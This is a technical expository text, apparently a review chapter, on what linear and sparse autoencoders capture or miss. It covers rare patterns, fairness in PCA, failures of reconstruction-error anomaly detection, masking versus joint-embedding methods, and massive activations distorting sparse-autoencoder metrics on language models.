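Suppose a pattern has size a in a share p of the samples and is absent from the rest. Its mean is pa and its average square is pa², so its variance is

pa² − (pa)² = p(1 − p)a².

Size can therefore make up for rarity. The table applies the formula to x₄, with x₁, x₂ and x₃ keeping their variances of 9, 4 and 1:

| Size of the pattern | Share of samples | Variance | Rank among the four directions |
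|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.0396 | last |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | tied with x₃ |
| 2 | 99% | 0.0396 | last |
| 0.398 | 50% | 0.0396 | last |
| 40 | 1% | 15.84 | first |

Scratches on 1% of the parts would overtake x₃ in variance at a size of about 10, x₂ at about 20 and x₁ at about 30. At size 40, the scratch direction would be the first component. The best network with k = 1 would use its only code value to record whether a part has a scratch and would return the mean of x₁, x₂ and x₃ for every part. A wider network with small, equal starting strengths would learn the scratch first instead of last. Delisle and Tan's language-model activations are a real example of one direction dominating the variance.

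A pattern's variance rises with its frequency p only until the pattern appears in half the samples. Beyond that, its absence is the rarer event and the variance falls. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, a pattern of size 2 cannot have a variance above 1.

Pooling groups of samples similarly reduces the variance along a direction specific to one group. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) considers data from M equally large groups. Suppose a factory makes M kinds of part. Every kind varies along a shared direction with variance 1, and each kind also varies with variance 4 along a separate direction that is constant for the other kinds. In the pooled data, each separate direction has variance 4/M. With two kinds, this variance is 2, so the separate directions rank above the shared one. With 100 kinds, it is 0.04. The shared direction ranks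 first whenever there are more than four kinds, and a narrow linear autoencoder then keeps the variation that all the parts share and drops the variation specific to each kind. The proof assumes that the separate directions are at right angles and that every group has the same mean.

### Rare patterns inside the principal subspace

The formula gives a pattern's rank only if no other variation lies along the pattern's direction. Suppose instead that a rare fault adds 2 to x₁ in 1% of the parts, independently of everything else. The variance of x₁ rises from 9 to 9.0396, and any network that keeps x₁ reproduces the fault exactly.

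However, the code does not distinguish faulty parts from normal ones. An extra 2 is less than one standard deviation of x₁, so a faulty part has the same code as a slightly larger normal part. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that the network has a feature for the pattern, or that someone could find the pattern by inspecting the code.

A fault can also lie partly inside the subspace. If it adds √2 to x₁ and √2 to x₄, its total size is again 2. A network with k = 3 reproduces the change in x₁ but almost none of the change in x₄, so the reconstruction looks like a larger part without a scratch, and the squared error is about 2 instead of about 4.

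### What the average hides

With k = 3, the original network's loss of 0.0396 comes almost entirely from squared errors of about 3.92 on the scratched parts. If the pattern instead had size 0.398 and appeared on half the parts, the network would return the pattern's mean value of 0.199, and the squared error would be 0.0396 on every part. The two networks have the same loss and FVU, even though the original makes large errors on only one part in a hundred while the other makes a small error on every part.

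A histogram of per-sample errors shows the difference, even without scratch labels, but it is less useful when the network also drops other directions. With k = 2, the squared error also includes x₃², so it averages 4.92 on scratched parts and 1 on the rest. If x₃ is Gaussian, about 2.7% of the unscratched parts have an error above 4.92. Among 10,000 parts, that is about 260 unscratched parts, while only 100 parts are scratched.

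An average can also hide differences between groups of similar size. *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) reports real datasets on which PCA has a higher reconstruction error for women than for men, or for less educated people than for more educated people. Sample counts alone do not explain this. Suppose two equally large groups vary along different directions, with variance 9 in the first group and 1 in the second. The pooled variances are 4.5 and 0.5, so a network with k = 1 reconstructs the first group perfectly and captures none of the variation in the second.

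Some groups are harder to compress than others, so a higher error is not always caused by the shared code. *Achieving Fair PCA Using Joint Eigenvalue Decomposition* (2025) therefore subtracts from each group's error the error of the best projection of the same width fitted to that group alone. In the example, a projection fitted to the second group would have no error, so that group's whole error of 1 comes from sharing a code with the first.

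### Do anomalies reconstruct badly?

To detect anomalies, engineers often train an autoencoder on normal data and flag any input with a large reconstruction error. Lu's textbook on generative models (2026) gives the usual explanation that the model cannot reconstruct anomalous patterns accurately because they were absent from its training data. PCA can be used the same way, and *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) treats PCA reconstruction error as the default baseline for such methods.

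The running example shows where this reasoning fails. The table gives the k = 3 network's squared error for four parts, each average except in the ways mentioned. The last column gives the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the deviation along each component by that component's standard deviation before combining the results.

| Part | Squared error | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| No scratch | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
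| x₁ ten standard deviations from its mean | 0.0004 | 10 |
| Faint scratch of size 0.5 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| Scratch of size 2 | 3.92 | 9.9 |

The second part is 30 units from normal, but the network reproduces x₁ at any size, so the error does not change. The faint scratch is 60 times smaller but raises the error 576-fold. Reconstruction error measures only how far an input lies from the principal subspace, so an input can lie far from the data within that subspace without raising the error.

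This can help when the interesting changes occur in minor directions. *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?* (2019) shows that, for pairs of variables, the minor component is more sensitive if a single mean shifts, one variance grows or the correlation changes. The leading component is more sensitive if one variance shrinks, unless the correlation is close to 1. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) found that inputs from outside a classifier's training distribution varied more than normal inputs even along components that explained very little of the training data's variance.

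A network that omits a rare pattern can therefore detect it well. With k = 3, the reconstruction error is large enough to flag every scratch of size 2, but with k = 4 the network eventually learns to reconstruct scratches and that error disappears. If the engineers remove all scratched parts from the training data, x₄ has no variance, and a linear network with small starting weights never learns to reproduce it.

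Larger anomalies in the training data can be harder to detect afterwards. If 1% of the training parts have scratches of size 40, a network with k = 3 keeps x₄ and drops x₃. It reproduces the scratches perfectly, so scratched parts have the same average error as the others.

An anomaly can even lower the error. Suppose k = 2 and a broken sensor always returns the mean of x₃. The average error falls from 1.04 to 0.04, so parts measured with the broken sensor look more normal than parts measured with a working one.

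### Proofs and counterexamples

Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that the failure along x₁ is general. Any point in the principal subspace is its own projection, so PCA reconstructs it with zero error. As a point moves outwards within the subspace from the projection of a training point on the outer edge of the data, its distance to the projection of every training point grows without limit. By Pythagoras' theorem, its distance to each training point is at least as large. PCA therefore perfectly reconstructs points arbitrarily far from all the training data.

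The proof also holds for an optimal linear autoencoder, with or without bias terms. Bouman and Heskes credit Bourlard and Kamp with much of this argument. The training set in the proof contains only normal data, so contamination cannot be the cause.

They then trained small nonlinear networks on two-dimensional artificial data with a code width of 1. The ReLU networks reconstructed points almost perfectly in large areas well outside the data. Beyond the edge of the data, no further ReLU units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. If the encoder and decoder don't match exactly there, the error eventually grows with distance.

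Sigmoid units level off, which stopped the network from reconstructing distant points. But when the training data formed two separate clusters, a sigmoid network had low error in a band between them, where there were no data.

For a more realistic test, Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code width of 2. They decoded points from across the code space into images and ran each image back through the network. One image that resembled none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. A network trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

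These images are weaker evidence about ordinary use than a reader might infer from the numbers, because the decoder produced them and the search selected them for low error. They matter most where someone might look for inputs that escape detection. Bouman and Heskes also report that the failures depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and that some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the data and returned after the next. One region outside the bulk of the data was harmless because it contained 1s drawn at an unusual slant.

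Detection should also work fairly often, because a deviation in a random direction has on average only k/d of its squared length inside the principal subspace. For 784-pixel images and k = 2, that is about 0.3%, so almost all of the deviation would show up in a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error. Real anomalies are not random, though. A wrong digit is made of pen strokes, like the right ones, so more of its deviation may lie inside the subspace.

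Bouman and Heskes recommend searching a trained network for low-error anomalies before relying on it. A grid search is enough for a code width of 2, and gradient-based optimisation could work for wider codes. Checking for unusual codes as well as large errors would catch the part with an extreme x₁, but Bouman and Heskes warn that anomalies can also have codes close to those of normal data.

### Tests on real and simulated anomalies

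Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and real images of the other digits as anomalies. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly has a higher error than a random normal image. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Bouman and Heskes' network scored 0.866, so its error helped distinguish anomalies from normal images. Increasing the code width to 9 raised the score to 0.893.

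Detection rates again varied widely between digits, which the average doesn't show. Yamaç and colleagues added a second autoencoder that expands the first one's nine-value code to 60 values and then reconstructs the code. They set the thresholds to falsely flag about 5% of normal images. The image reconstruction error flagged 97% of the 2s and 95% of the 0s but only 12% of the 1s and 10% of the 9s. The second autoencoder's error flagged 58% of the 1s, but 87% of the 9s passed both checks.

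Yamaç and colleagues argue that the 1s lie close to combinations of the normal digits. A linear autoencoder cannot exclude such combinations. If normal parts vary along x₁ or along x₂ but never both at once, a linear network that reproduces both kinds also reproduces every sum of the two. In a small artificial test of this problem, a linear network had an AUC of 0.456 and a ReLU network an AUC of 1. A nonlinear network can exclude the combinations, but the reconstruction loss does not require it to, because the combinations never occur in training.

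They also found that reconstruction error can fall when an image gets worse, as it did with the broken sensor, but this time in a nonlinear network. A large VAE reconstructed strongly blurred photographs with nearly nine times less squared error than sharp ones. Over seven tests with blur, its average AUC was 0.133, far worse than guessing. Blurring removes fine detail, which a VAE tends to reconstruct poorly, so a blurred image has less for it to get wrong.

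To counter these failures, Yamaç and colleagues trained networks to restore deliberately damaged images and penalised them for reproducing the damage. Average AUC on rain rose from 0.440 for a plain autoencoder to 0.946, although the training damage included no rain. The gain on the digits was much smaller, from 0.893 to 0.897, or 0.909 with the second autoencoder.

The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, trained an autoencoder on simulated jets (sprays of particles) from collisions that produce top quarks. Each jet had eight measurements, and the code width was 6. The anomalies were jets containing hypothetical dark-matter particles. The AUC rose early in training, then fell to about 0.5 while the error on normal jets kept decreasing. Reducing the code width to 5, 4, 3 or 2 did not help.

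This rise and fall could occur if normal and anomalous jets share the directions learned later, but the physicists did not measure the order of learning. Stopping training at the peak would have avoided the problem, but finding the peak requires labelled anomalies, which are usually unavailable. They instead generated inputs that the network reconstructs well and trained it until those inputs matched the distribution of the normal jets. This restored good detection across many kinds of simulated anomaly, even without a bottleneck.

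The shape of the data can also cause false alarms. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (2021) points out that for certain shapes, some normal points will always look anomalous. The circle from the previous section is a simple case, since points near the break in its code have large errors even though they are as common as any others.

*Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) concludes that reconstruction error is an effective anomaly score. It uses ten autoencoders that reproduced the common features of starlight well, and flags spectra with large errors in several of them. Requiring several networks to agree reduces the influence of any one random start, but the method still misses unusual spectra that all ten reconstruct well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, includes an autoencoder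 among its detectors but warns against reading the autoencoder's error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

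## Variance and usefulness

The variance of a direction does not determine how useful it is. In the running example, a code that keeps x₁, x₂ and x₃ predicts x₁ perfectly but is useless for detecting scratches. Balestriero and LeCun made the stronger claim that, for photographs, the high-variance directions an autoencoder keeps are the least useful for recognising objects. Their evidence supports this for some datasets but not for others.

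### The argument from image recognition

The argument has three premises: reconstruction favours the directions with the most pixel variance, the autoencoder learns those directions first, and they contain little of the information useful for classification. For linear networks, the first premise is the PCA theorem.

To test the third premise, Balestriero and LeCun used TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They projected all the images, for both training and testing, onto some of the principal components. They then trained a small convolutional network to classify the results. Its accuracy was 45% with the leading components that hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the minor components that hold only 20%. (The two sets overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100.)

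The leading components are still quite useful, since random guessing among 200 classes would be right only 0.5% of the time. The comparison also matches the two sets by variance, not by number of components. A few components hold most of the variance in natural images, so the bottom set contains many more components and may do better partly for that reason. The classifier also received filtered images rather than an autoencoder's code, so the test measures the information in each subspace, not how easily a classifier could extract it from a code.

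The evidence for the second premise comes from tracking the reconstructions of fully connected and convolutional autoencoders during training. Both kinds learned the leading principal components first. In linear networks, the time to learn a component is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is its eigenvalue, so if the eigenvalues fall exponentially from one component to the next, the learning times rise exponentially.

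Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this explains the long training of masked autoencoders (MAEs), which hide patches of an image and learn to reconstruct them. An MAE's code is still improving for recognition after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. But whether the explanation holds depends on the network, since the Ising autoencoders and U-Nets described earlier learned many components at the same time.

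### Measuring the match between a task and the components

Balestriero and LeCun also derived a measure of how well a linear autoencoder's code suits a task. For a single numerical label, it reduces to

alignment(k) = (r₁² + … + r_k²) / (r₁² + … + r_d²),

where rᵢ is the correlation between the label and the ith component. An alignment of 1 means that a linear predictor does as well with the k leading components as with all of them. With k = 3, the running example has an alignment of 1 if the label is x₁ and 0 if the label is the presence of a scratch. If the label is x₁ + 3x₃, each component accounts for half of its variance, so the alignment is 0.5 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3.

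Across the seven image datasets tested, alignment was high for images without backgrounds, even when the code width k was only 20% of the input dimension d. It was lower for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but 10 classes instead of 100. For TinyImagenet, it rose linearly with k and reached 1 only at k = d.

A straight line means that each component adds about the same amount, whatever its variance. For TinyImagenet, variance therefore seems almost unrelated to usefulness, which is a weaker result than minor components being more useful. Some of the rise may also be due to chance, because the measure uses training error. Even random labels would produce a straight line, since every component is equally likely to match them by accident.

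The theory covers linear autoencoders and those that pair a powerful nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder. Balestriero and LeCun claim that it also describes the start of training with any decoder, but their proof covers only linear decoders.

### Equal reconstruction, unequal codes

A wide code can serve both reconstruction and recognition. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders based on ResNet-34, a deep convolutional network, on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One network in each pair only learned to reconstruct its input. The other had the same settings but was also trained to classify the images, using a linear classifier on its code. For the same reconstruction loss on both training and test images, classification accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to almost 90%.

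In the running example, adding x₄ to the code lowers the loss by only 0.28% of the total variance, but it makes it possible to detect scratches perfectly instead of guessing.

However, the better network in each pair learned from labels, so the experiment shows that a code good for both purposes exists but doesn't show that reconstruction alone would find it. Balestriero and LeCun argue that a wide enough autoencoder will eventually include the useful features, and that the necessary width grows with the image's resolution and the complexity of its background. Even then, the features may be hard for a classifier to use. A linear autoencoder with k = d can keep all the information in the image, but its code is then an invertible linear transformation of the pixels, so a linear classifier does no better with the code than with the original image.

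### Why masking can help and Gaussian noise cannot

Suppose the inputs to a denoising autoencoder contain independent Gaussian noise of variance s² in every direction. Keeping a component of variance λ then lowers the loss by

λ² / (λ + s²).

With s² = 1, this is 8.1 for x₁, 3.2 for x₂, 0.5 for x₃ and 0.0015 for x₄. The order is the same as without noise for any s², so a network of a given width always keeps the same subspace. The noise only shrinks the components, and a linear classifier can undo the shrinking by adjusting its weights. Balestriero and LeCun concluded that this kind of noise cannot improve the code for any task. Their proof applies to linear networks with noise equally strong in every direction.

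Masking can change the order because a feature that appears in many measurements is still visible when some of them are hidden. Suppose k = 1 and the data consist of one measurement with variance 4 and four identical copies of another, each with variance 0.8. The copies' shared direction has variance 3.2, which is less than 4, so an ordinary autoencoder keeps the single measurement.

When each measurement is hidden half the time, keeping the single measurement lowers the loss by only 2, because it is often missing from the input. Keeping the shared direction lowers the loss by 2.56, because at least one copy is usually present. The masked autoencoder therefore keeps the shared direction, even though it has less variance.

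Masking helps only if the task needs features that are spread across the input. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, it improved the alignment between reconstruction and classification for CIFAR-100, especially with narrow codes. For Arabic digits, where the two were already well aligned, masking did harm unless it hid single pixels rather than patches. The best patch size also varied between datasets and is hard to choose without knowing the task.

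Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Components*, hid principal components instead of patches and trained a network to predict them from the remaining components. Because the components are uncorrelated, a linear network could learn nothing from this task, but a nonlinear network can use other kinds of dependence between them.

On five datasets of small images, hiding principal components gave better codes for classification than hiding patches. With a linear classifier on the code, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.5% to 22.5% on TinyImagenet. When Bizeul and colleagues also trained the encoder on the labels, the gains were only 4.3 and 1.7 percentage points. For these figures, they used labels to choose the best amount of masking for each method. Hiding components that held about 20% of the variance was at or near the best setting on every dataset.

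### Predicting codes instead of pixels

Joint-embedding methods make two altered versions, or views, of each input and train an encoder to give both the same code, rather than reconstructing the input. A second requirement stops the encoder from doing this trivially by giving every input the same code. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a variant that predicts the code of a hidden part of the input, or of the next moment in a sequence, from what is visible.

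Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved the linear versions of both approaches. Let s² now be the variance that the alterations add along a particular direction. Reconstruction ranks directions by λ²/(λ + s²), as before, while joint embedding ranks them by

λ / (λ + s²),

which is the fraction of a view's variance that both views share. If s² is the same in every direction, this also puts the leading components first. The methods differ when the alterations affect some directions more than others.

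Joint embedding is safer when the irrelevant directions have high variance, and reconstruction is safer when they have low variance. For example, suppose k = 1, the task needs x₂, and the alterations add variance 1 along x₂. If x₁ is an irrelevant background, joint embedding learns x₂ instead of x₁ once the alterations add more than 2.25 along x₁, while reconstruction requires more than 16.3. If x₁ is absent and the irrelevant direction is x₃, reconstruction learns x₂ even without alterations along x₃, while joint embedding requires them to add more than 0.25.

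Experiments with deep networks were consistent with the high-variance case. Van Assel and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs with noise, blur or pixelation. When they increased the corruption from mild to severe, an MAE lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for the joint-embedding methods DINO and BYOL.

*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses how the modes of a linear JEPA grow from small starting weights. Whether a mode grows depends on the predictor's weights and on how much of the component survives masking relative to its variance. Multiplying the component's variance by a hundred does not change this condition for growth. Variance still matters, though, because according to the paper's equation, if two modes meet the condition equally well, the one with more variance grows faster.

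The shape of the mask can matter more than the choice between pixels and codes. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained the same encoder to predict either pixels or codes, hiding the same number of patches in different arrangements. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Hidden region | Predicting pixels | Predicting codes (JEPA) |
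|---|---|---|
| Thin strips | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| Scattered patches | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2% | 49.1% |
| Four blocks | 59.8% | 64.3% |
| Two blocks | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| One block | 58.3% | 62.9% |

Xie and Alanwar explain that a network can fill in strips and scattered patches by smoothing between nearby visible pixels, without recognising what the image shows. A JEPA is more vulnerable to this shortcut because its encoder also produces the targets and can make them easy to fill in. When they used a fixed, pretrained encoder to produce the targets, scattered patches reached 67.3% and four blocks 68.8%. Most of these results come from two runs of one small network, and the explanation failed on audio data.

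### Is reconstruction to blame?

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, compared the two approaches on artificial data in which they knew which variables mattered. Four signal variables rotate smoothly over time, and four distractors drift independently of them. Each of the 20 measurements is a linear mixture of all eight variables, plus noise. The task was to recover the signals from a code of width 4 using linear regression.

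As the distractors became stronger, the score of a variational autoencoder fell to about zero, while a JEPA's stayed high. The comparison was unfair, since only the JEPA was trained to predict the next time step. When Potapov and colleagues trained the autoencoder to do this too, it scored 10–20%. A random projection of the measurements did better than either autoencoder, because random directions usually contain some of the signal, whereas the autoencoder had filled its code with distractors.

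With weak distractors, PCA placed the signals in components 1–4. As the distractors grew stronger, they occupied those components and the signals moved to components 5–8. Components 5–8 then recovered the signals better than the JEPA did, including at high noise levels.

The signals therefore remained recoverable under reconstruction. A linear autoencoder with a code width of 8 would have kept both groups, but one with a width of 4 could keep only one, and it kept the group with more variance. *VJEPA* (2026) describes a similar test in which the code width is set to 4 so that only one group fits.

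PCA does not show which components contain the signals, so one has to know that they are in components 5–8 to use them. Potapov and colleagues therefore built an autoencoder that reconstructs the data from a wider code and learns to select the four entries that are easiest to predict over time. It matched or outperformed the JEPA but had trouble when there were no distractors, because entries that are always zero are also easy to predict.

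This is a small linear test with a known number of signals, and the results varied considerably between runs. Each distractor keeps 0.9 of its value from one step to the next, so 81% of its variance is predictable one step ahead. Selecting by predictability works only if the signals are more predictable than the distractors.

### Predictable distractions

A background that never changes is perfectly predictable, so predictive methods can learn it instead of the things that move. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) describes this failure in a method that gives similar codes to nearby moments of a recording and different codes to different recordings. If each recording has its own fixed background, the background alone can distinguish them, and the code loses the moving system. Contrasting moments within the same recording removes this shortcut because those moments share the same background.

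JEPAs that predict how a robot's surroundings will change have the same weakness. In *Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026), adding a fixed noise pattern to the images kept one such model, LeWM, from learning anything about how objects move. In *CF-JEPA* (2026), LeWM failed even with the fewest visual distractions tested.

*Predictive Closure* (2026) points out that the JEPA loss does not specify which features the code should contain. The encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so the predictor adapts to whatever the encoder keeps. Predictability, like variance, is therefore a rule of thumb for importance, and the two fail on different data.

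### When a task needs the detail

Keeping the detail in an image helps with some tasks. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Pixio, a large MAE trained on two billion images from the web, with DINOv3, a strong joint-embedding model. Without further training of either encoder, Pixio estimated distances in indoor photographs more accurately, with a typical error of 0.268 metres compared with 0.320 for DINOv3. It was also better at reconstructing scenes in three dimensions.

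DINOv3 classified ImageNet photographs more accurately with a linear classifier. Part of that lead may come from its training data, about 10% of which were ImageNet images, whereas Yang and colleagues did not deliberately include any. The gap narrowed considerably when they trained the last block of each encoder for classification.

Pixio still needed suitable masks. In the original MAE design, hiding blocks of 2 × 2 patches instead of single patches raised the ImageNet accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier using the image codes by 19 percentage points. Blocks of 8 × 8 patches gave poor results because the network could no longer predict what they hid.

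The variance along a direction does not show whether the direction matters or is noise. In the fossil data, the second component separates the two groups of teeth, but a biologist comparing the animals' sizes would need the first. The covariance matrix is the same for both tasks, so it cannot determine which component to keep.

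## Autoencoders trained on language-model activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates these lists, and the last layer turns them into a prediction of the next token. The lists passed between layers are the model's activations. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, and Qwen-2.5-7B uses 3,584.

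Activations hold what the model has computed about the text so far, but as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, people cannot easily decode them. Researchers therefore train autoencoders on activations, hoping for a code that is easier to read. They use the reconstruction loss to check that the code has not left much out, so they need to know what information can be missing even when the loss is low.

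### Wide codes with few active entries

The code of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is usually wider than its input, but only a few entries can be active (nonzero) at once. In the TopK design, the encoder computes a value for every entry, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Other designs add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the values because they cannot be negative. Each entry has its own direction in the decoder, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active entries' directions, each multiplied by its entry's value. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary.

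An SAE can handle rare patterns better than PCA because it can use different directions for different inputs, while PCA uses the same k directions for all of them. Suppose an SAE for the running example has seven entries: one for the scratch, and two each for x₁, x₂ and x₃, because positive and negative values need separate entries. At most three can be active at once. Three are enough to fully reconstruct a part without a scratch. On a scratched part, the SAE must leave out one of the four values, and the TopK rule drops the smallest. The SAE's average loss is below 0.01, compared with 0.0396 for PCA with k = 3, which misses every scratch.

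Delisle and Tan measured this advantage on real activations, excluding the first principal component. PCA with the same 64 components for every token left 54% of the remaining variance in GPT-2's activations unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token reduced this to 36%, and an SAE with 64 active entries left 14%.

A rare pattern still gets a dictionary entry only if that entry reduces the squared error. An entry for the scratch can lower the average loss by at most 0.0396, the variance of x₄. If the dictionary is too small to hold every pattern, the optimum leaves out those that would lower the loss least.

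### One component with almost all the variance

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on ten language models, the largest with 70 billion weights. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. This results from "massive activations", enormous values that appear in a few coordinates for a small share of tokens. Like the scratches of size 40 in the earlier example, they are rare but large enough to dominate the variance.

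In some models, nearly all of these values belong to the first token of a text. Leaving that token out reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The first component's dominance comes from training the language model. In several middle layers of Pythia-160M, this component held more than 90% of the variance, compared with about 4–5% in the same layers of untrained copies.

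Because the FVU weights each direction by its share of the variance, the first component dominates the score. If w₁ is that component's share, then

FVU = w₁ × FVU₁ + (1 − w₁) × FVU_rest,

where FVU₁ is the unexplained fraction along the first component and FVU_rest is the unexplained fraction outside it. The SAEs reproduced the first component so well that it accounted for less than 0.3% of their total error. The first term is therefore negligible, and

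FVU_rest ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, so FVU_rest is about 890 times the reported FVU. A reported FVU of 0.037% therefore corresponds to an FVU_rest of 33%. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% across the models Delisle and Tan measured.

| Model | Variance in the first component | FVU | FVU outside the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
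| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

By FVU alone, the Qwen SAE looks much better than the Gemma SAE, but it explains less of the variance outside the first component.

Many released SAEs avoid most of this distortion because of how their designers prepare the data. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every token's activations to the same length. On the rescaled data, one such SAE's FVU outside the first component was 1.03 times its total FVU. On the original activations, the ratio was 10.9. The Qwen Scope SAEs, built for Qwen models, were trained without extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan tested its SAEs for early and middle layers on all tokens, the ratio was between 92 and 220. Excluding about 0.8% of tokens brought it down to about 1.03.

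The language model's predictions depend on the first component, even though it may contain little information about the text. Delisle and Tan replaced the component's value with its average over all tokens and measured the model's cross-entropy error. The error rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2 and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they used the average for each token position instead, GPT-2's error stayed at 3.93. The component must therefore have roughly the right value in GPT-2, but the token's position is enough to determine that value. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the position averages still raised the error to 4.44.

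### Many ways to rebuild one direction

Researchers often rank SAE entries by how much the language model's prediction error rises when they set an entry to zero. Delisle and Tan found that, in the most affected models, the most important entries were less likely to recur across training runs than entries chosen at random. They trained several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting weights, and counted an entry as recurring if another SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important entries did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 random entries.

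The explanation resembles the ambiguity in linear codes, where many pairs of matrices give the same reconstruction. Suppose an activation consists only of a signal of size a along the first component. One entry pointing along the component can reproduce it. So can two entries that lean 80° to opposite sides of the component, each with the value 2.88a. Their sideways parts cancel, and their parts along the component add up to a. Any other angle below 90° and any sideways direction also work, so each training run can reach a different solution.

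This also makes the importance scores misleading. Setting one of the two leaning entries to zero leaves a squared error of about 8.3a², because the other's sideways part no longer cancels. Setting both to zero leaves an error of only a². To test whether lost cancellation caused the damage in real models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each important entry, leaving the first component intact. In four models, this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage.

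In each SAE, 38 to 106 entries, about 1% of the active dictionary, partly followed the first component. Almost none of them recurred. Doubling the width of the GPT-2 dictionary did not change the number of these entries.

An L1 penalty should favour a single aligned entry, because the two leaning entries need a total value of 5.76a instead of a. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 entries that recurred between runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But the number of partly aligned entries also rose, from about 65 to 1,307, and most of them now recurred, so the penalty did not reduce the solution to a single entry.

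Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found a simpler arrangement in Gemma 2 2B, where two entries with nearly opposite directions consistently reproduced most of the first component, one for each sign. The other leading components had no entries of their own. This fits Delisle and Tan's results for the same model, where two closely aligned entries recurred in every run and the most important entries were mostly stable.

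Sun and colleagues also asked why some SAE entries are active on more than 10% of tokens, even though SAEs are designed to make activity rare. They removed these entries' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. Almost no frequently active entries appeared, which suggests that the original ones reflect something in the activations rather than a fault in training. Some of them track a token's position in a sentence. Longer training also did not reduce the number of frequently active entries.

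### Removing the first component before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the first component from every activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. Unlike whitening, this does not change the relative variances of the other components.

| Model | Top 50 entries that recur, standard SAE | Top 50 that recur, component removed | FVU outside the component, standard SAE | FVU outside the component, component removed |
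|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 73% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 94.5% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 99.5% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 94.5% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The gain in reconstruction is large only for Qwen-2.5-7B. On tokens with massive activations, its standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active entries on directions that partly followed the first component, leaving almost none for the rest of the activation. These tokens made up 1.9% of the total but accounted for two-thirds of the improvement. The new method stores one extra number per token, the value of the first component, but this explains little of Qwen's gain, since the method kept 99.4% of it with 63 active entries instead of 64.

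Replacing the activations in Qwen-2.5-7B with the new reconstructions also damaged its predictions 44% less than replacing them with the standard ones. In the other models tested, the damage was about 1% to 11% less.

Better reconstruction did not make the entries much more useful for classifying text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers on 20 entries from each SAE, and average accuracy over four tasks differed by less than one percentage point between the two methods.

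The ranking of entries mattered more in a grammar test. Delisle and Tan chose five of the top 50 entries and copied their values from a sentence with a different subject, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the first component before training raised the success rates to 7%, 38% and 2%. Keeping the standard SAE but excluding the entries that partly followed the component gave 9%, 32% and 4%. The standard SAEs had therefore already learned useful entries that the ranking had hidden.

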